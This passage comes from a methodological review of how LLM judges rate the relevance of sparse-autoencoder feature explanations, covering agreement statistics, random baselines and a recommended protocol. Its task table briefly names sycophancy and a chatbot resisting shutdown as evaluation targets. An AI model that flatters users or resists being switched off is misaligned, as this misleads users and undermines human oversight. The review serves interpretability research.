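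For each feature, GPT-4o mini first summarises the ten text spans that activate it most, of up to 32 tokens each. It can answer "Cannot Tell" if it finds no pattern. In a separate conversation, it checks whether its summary fits the spans. It then receives the feature's name, several spans and the guideline for the task, and writes a short analysis that ends with "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No". The method drops only the features labelled "No".

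| Task | What the guideline lists | Missing features |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection: is a user's intention harmful? | Violent and non-violent crimes, sexual crimes, defamation, theft of intellectual property, requests for private information, demeaning people for personal characteristics, self-harm, seeking erotica | 214 |
| Reward modelling: which of two answers would people prefer? | Clear and polite language, answers to hard questions, awareness of international differences, asking for clarification, avoiding rambling, broad knowledge | 312 |
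| Sycophancy: does a chatbot agree too readily? | Repeating the user's view, changing an answer to suit the user, giving different users opposite answers, trying to please instead of being correct | 5 |
| Survival instinct: does a chatbot resist being switched off? | Wanting to avoid shutdown, reluctance to be shut down, wanting to stay on | 7 |
| Instruction following | Keeping to constraints, using the requested format, covering every part of a request, adopting a requested style, being concise, reasoning where needed | 2,004 |

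The last column counts features that GPT-4o mini accepted and that were active in a reference collection but not in the starting data. The counts are therefore lower limits, and GPT-4o mini judged at least 3.1% of the SAE's features relevant to instruction following and at least 0.3% relevant to toxicity. The reference collections differ between tasks, so the counts cannot be used to tell which task has the higher relevance rate.

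The prompts encourage leniency, with instructions that a feature need not satisfy every rule and that the judge should not be "too mean". The toxicity prompt specifies an objective judgement, while those for the other four tasks specify a subjective one.

None of the prompts defines the four labels. *Less is Enough* created the scale by splitting the single middle category of an earlier scale in two. The labels express confidence, so "Maybe" could mean that a feature is weakly related or that the judge is unsure. The 0-to-4 scale that Karvonen and colleagues used is clearer on this point because it ties each rating to the share of examples that relate to the concept.

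Some of the published verdicts are easy to accept. For toxicity, GPT-4o mini gave a "Yes" to a feature for questions about robbery and a "No" to a feature for the word "According". Other verdicts are harder to derive from the rubrics. A feature for cheating in exams received a "Yes" for toxicity, although cheating is not on the rubric's list and is usually not a crime. A feature for recipe ingredients received a "Yes" for instruction following because ingredient lists are precise and structured.

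The judge was also inconsistent about whether a user's words count. For reward modelling, it rejected a feature for phrases such as "how to" because they show what a user needs, not how well the chatbot helps. For survival instinct, it accepted a feature for insults such as "How incompetent are you?", although these also come from the user and none of the feature's example spans mentions shutdown. The guidelines for both tasks describe what the chatbot does. A rule about whose words count would have settled both cases.

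A rubric should also specify whether something that merely accompanies a class is relevant to it. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, looked for the smallest sets of concepts that were enough to preserve an image classifier's prediction. "Harbour" was enough for some images of ships, and "forest" for some images of deer. Both concepts describe the background, so a classifier that relies on them may fail on a deer in a car park. A lenient judge would still call them relevant, because ships dock in harbours and deer live in forests. If the purpose is to find spurious features, the rubric should count such concepts as irrelevant.

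### Checking the judge against people

To check GPT-4o mini, *Less is Enough* had two graduate-level annotators independently label features that the model had accepted. They saw the same text spans. A feature counted as confirmed only if both called it relevant, and as irrelevant only if both called it irrelevant.

| Task | Confirmed relevant | Irrelevant | Unclear or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
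| Toxicity detection | 84% | 5% | 11% |
| Reward modelling | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| Instruction following | 86% | 4% | 10% |

The reported sample size is 100 features per task in one place and 200 in another. The text also gives the unclear share as about 5%, which does not match the table.

This audit shows that most of the accepted features were relevant, but not how many relevant features GPT-4o mini rejected, because the annotators saw only accepted ones. Such errors are a realistic concern, since the judge that Karvonen and colleagues tested often gave related features the lowest rating. Annotators should therefore see both accepted and rejected features, without being told which are which.

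A further test deliberately added errors and measured their effect on toxicity detection. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, in per cent. Random guessing would score about 7, because about 7% of the test queries are toxic.

| Change to the judge's output | Overlap with the original missing features | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 62.6 |
| 10% of relevance labels wrong | 82.1% | 61.6 |
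| 20% of relevance labels wrong | 66.5% | 59.7 |
| 20% of summaries cut short | 100% | 61.8 |
| 20% of summaries swapped for those of other features | 100% | 58.9 |

Wrong summaries lowered the score slightly more than wrong relevance labels did. With a fifth of the summaries swapped, the method scored 58.8, about the same as its best competitor. In a separate comparison, choosing SAE features at random scored 50.6, about 12 points below the method's own selection. Relevance alone may account for less of that gap, because the method chose features that were both relevant and missing.

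The overlap figures suggest that the errors were milder than "20% of labels wrong" sounds. They match exactly what would happen if 43 of the 214 missing features dropped out and 43 others took their place:

(214 − 43) / (214 + 43) = 171 / 257 = 66.5%

When relevant features are rare, a judge's real errors may not balance in this way. Suppose 1% of the 65,536 features (655) are relevant, and the judge finds them all but wrongly accepts 2% of the rest. It then accepts about 1,300 irrelevant features, so two thirds of its selection is wrong. The human audit indicates that GPT-4o mini did much better, but the example shows why accuracy over all features is a poor measure of such a judge.

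### Screening features for a named topic

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a system that searches for features matching a topic the user names, without needing a classifier. It first compares each feature's activations on different groups of prompts and keeps the features for which the difference is statistically significant and large enough. An LLM judge then screens these candidates and keeps 0.2% to 4.0% of them.

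This pass rate is far below BERT's relevance rates, but the statistical step is deliberately permissive and passes on many candidates.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested the surviving features on five language families, Python code, mathematical notation and harmful content. For every topic, the features were significantly more active on prompts about the topic than on random control prompts. But the statistical step had already chosen features for a difference of this kind, so we can learn little about the judge from this result. Running the same test on the candidates the judge rejected would show whether its decisions improved on the statistical selection.

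InterpAgent can also revise an explanation before anyone judges its relevance. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, measures the activations, and changes the explanation where they don't match it. In one case, it changed an explanation about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting to one about informal French in that setting. Someone searching for French features would have rejected the original explanation.

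It is less clear how often revision helps. After up to four rounds, a revised explanation ranked above the original for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. However, the original was compared with as many as four revisions, and if all five explanations were equally good, at least one revision would rank above the original 80% of the time. These percentages therefore do not show that a typical revision is better than the original. Comparing only the original and the final revision, on new texts, would be more informative.

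### Reliability figures from other tasks

Researchers often justify an LLM judge by citing its agreement with people, but the figure may come from an easier or simply different task.

In intruder detection, a judge sees five short texts, four of which activate a feature, and has to pick the one that does not. The feature's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 20%. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 between people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this task. The score measures only whether a feature has a recognisable pattern, so a feature for semicolons could score 100% and still be irrelevant to every topic in AG News.

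The correlation covers 56 features, and Paulo and Belrose did the human scoring themselves. On 40 features with only three to five questions each, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69. The choice of model also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.64.

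Claude generally scored features lower than people did, even though it ranked them in nearly the same order. An LLM judging relevance could likewise rank explanations exactly as a person would and still produce a relevance rate of 40% where the person's is 60%. A study that reports a relevance rate therefore needs to compare the LLM's rate and individual decisions with the person's, in addition to reporting the correlation.

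Mai and colleagues report a κ of 0.79 for sorting features into categories. Two experts independently chose the same category for 84.2% of features, and a third expert settled the rest. Both experts could see GPT-4o's suggested categories, which may have led them to the same answers. To measure how well experts agree on their own, a study would need to have them choose before they see any suggestions.

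### Why high agreement can be uninformative

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own proportion of "relevant" answers but assigned them at random.

In this invented example, judges A and B each read the same 25 explanations.

| | B: relevant | B: irrelevant |
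|---|---|---|
| A: relevant | 22 | 2 |
| A: irrelevant | 1 | 0 |

They agree on 22 of 25, so pₒ = 0.88. A calls 24 explanations relevant (96%) and B calls 23 relevant (92%), which gives

pₑ = 0.96 × 0.92 + 0.04 × 0.08 = 0.886

κ = (0.88 − 0.886) / (1 − 0.886) ≈ −0.06

The judges agreed 88% of the time, which is no more than would be expected by chance. They rejected three explanations between them, and never the same one. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that they can recognise an irrelevant explanation. They may still be able to, because the list may have contained almost nothing to reject.

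Adding modules that are likely to be irrelevant makes the test informative. Suppose the same judges also read explanations of 25 random modules. Both accept 4 as relevant, A alone accepts 2, B alone accepts 1, and both reject 18. Agreement on all 50 explanations is still 88%, but A now accepts 60% of them and B 56%, so chance agreement pₑ falls to 0.51 and κ rises to 0.75.

The audit of toxicity features in *Less is Enough* has the same limitation as the list of 25, because nearly all the features were relevant. The annotators reached the same definite verdict on 89% of them. If they split between "relevant" and "irrelevant" on all of the other 11%, with each annotator choosing "relevant" for half of those, κ would be about 0.41.

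By contrast, the 84.2% agreement between the experts who sorted features into categories gives a high κ because there were many categories. The two reported figures imply chance agreement of only about 25%. Studies should publish the full table of answers so that readers can calculate any measure they prefer.

### Comparing with random modules

Interpreting the relevance rate also requires random modules. In another invented example, a judge accepts as relevant 24 of the 25 modules (96%) that a news classifier relies on. The judge also reads explanations of random modules from the same model, without knowing which modules are random.

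| Rate among random modules | Expected to pass, out of 25 | Rate among selected modules, relative to random |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 | 1.6 times as high |
| 10% | 2.5 | 9.6 times as high |

With a random rate of 60%, the classifier still seems to use modules with relevant explanations more often than chance, because a random set of 25 would have 24 or more relevant explanations only about once in 20,000 draws. But most modules in the model would be judged relevant, so that judgement is weak evidence that any one module is useful to the classifier. It would be much stronger evidence with a random rate of 10%.

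The figure of one in 20,000 assumes 25 independent judgements. If ten of the modules are the same factor at different layers, as in the AG News list, the evidence is much weaker.

The random sample has to be large enough to estimate the rate precisely. If the true rate is 60%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points with a sample of 25 and about 5 with a sample of 100.

The random comparison sample should also resemble the selected modules in layer and in how often they are active. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares 96 SAEs trained on the same GPT-2 activations with different random seeds. Some features reappeared in nearly every SAE (stable), and others in almost none (unstable). The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and 39% of their explanations contained the word "substring", compared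 with 11% for stable features. Explanations about fragments of words rarely match a topic. If a classifier mostly selects frequently active features, an unmatched random sample could contain too many features with such explanations, which would make the selected features look too relevant by comparison.

Random modules measure how lenient the judge is, while a model with random, untrained weights tests the explanations. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that SAEs trained on such models can still receive plausible explanations, so a plausible explanation is not enough to show that the language model has learned the concept it describes.

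### A recommended protocol

The following steps combine the safeguards from these studies with those that the BERT experiment lacked.

1. Write the criterion before selecting any modules. It should state the task and its labels, and whether a concept that merely accompanies a class counts. It should also explain how to treat vague explanations and single words, and include a few accepted and rejected examples. Try it on modules that will not be part of the experiment, revise it where judges disagree, and then leave it unchanged.

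2. Count repeated modules once. For transformer factors, this means merging the same factor at different layers unless its explanations clearly differ. For SAE features, one can compare their directions. Gerasimov and colleagues treat two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7. Report the relevance rate with and without repeats, because a signal that appears ten times may still matter greatly to the classifier.

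3. Mix in random modules, ideally about 100, from the same layers and with similar activation frequencies. Write their explanations with the same method and the same text collection, then shuffle them with the selected modules.

4. Have at least two judges work independently and blind. They should not see the weights, each other's answers or a language model's suggestions, or know which modules the classifier selected. An LLM judge should read each explanation in a new conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Compare it with people on explanations that it accepted and on explanations that it rejected, and publish the prompt along with all the answers.

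5. Score the accuracy of each explanation separately, on new texts from the classification task as well as from the general collection. Include texts that activate the module only weakly, because Paulo and Belrose found that features are harder to recognise from these. The relevance judges should not see the accuracy scores. Afterwards, report the relevance rate for all explanations and for the accurate ones alone.

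6. Ablate the selected modules and record how the probability of each class changes. Do the same with random modules of similar activation frequency. Since duplicates can hide each other's effects, ablate groups as well as single modules. Canizales and colleagues search for the smallest groups of concepts whose removal changes a prediction, which is one way to choose the groups. The test should also include outputs that ought to stay the same. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando suppressed a direction linked to refusing a dangerous request, they checked that the model still refused an unrelated illicit request and answered harmless questions normally.
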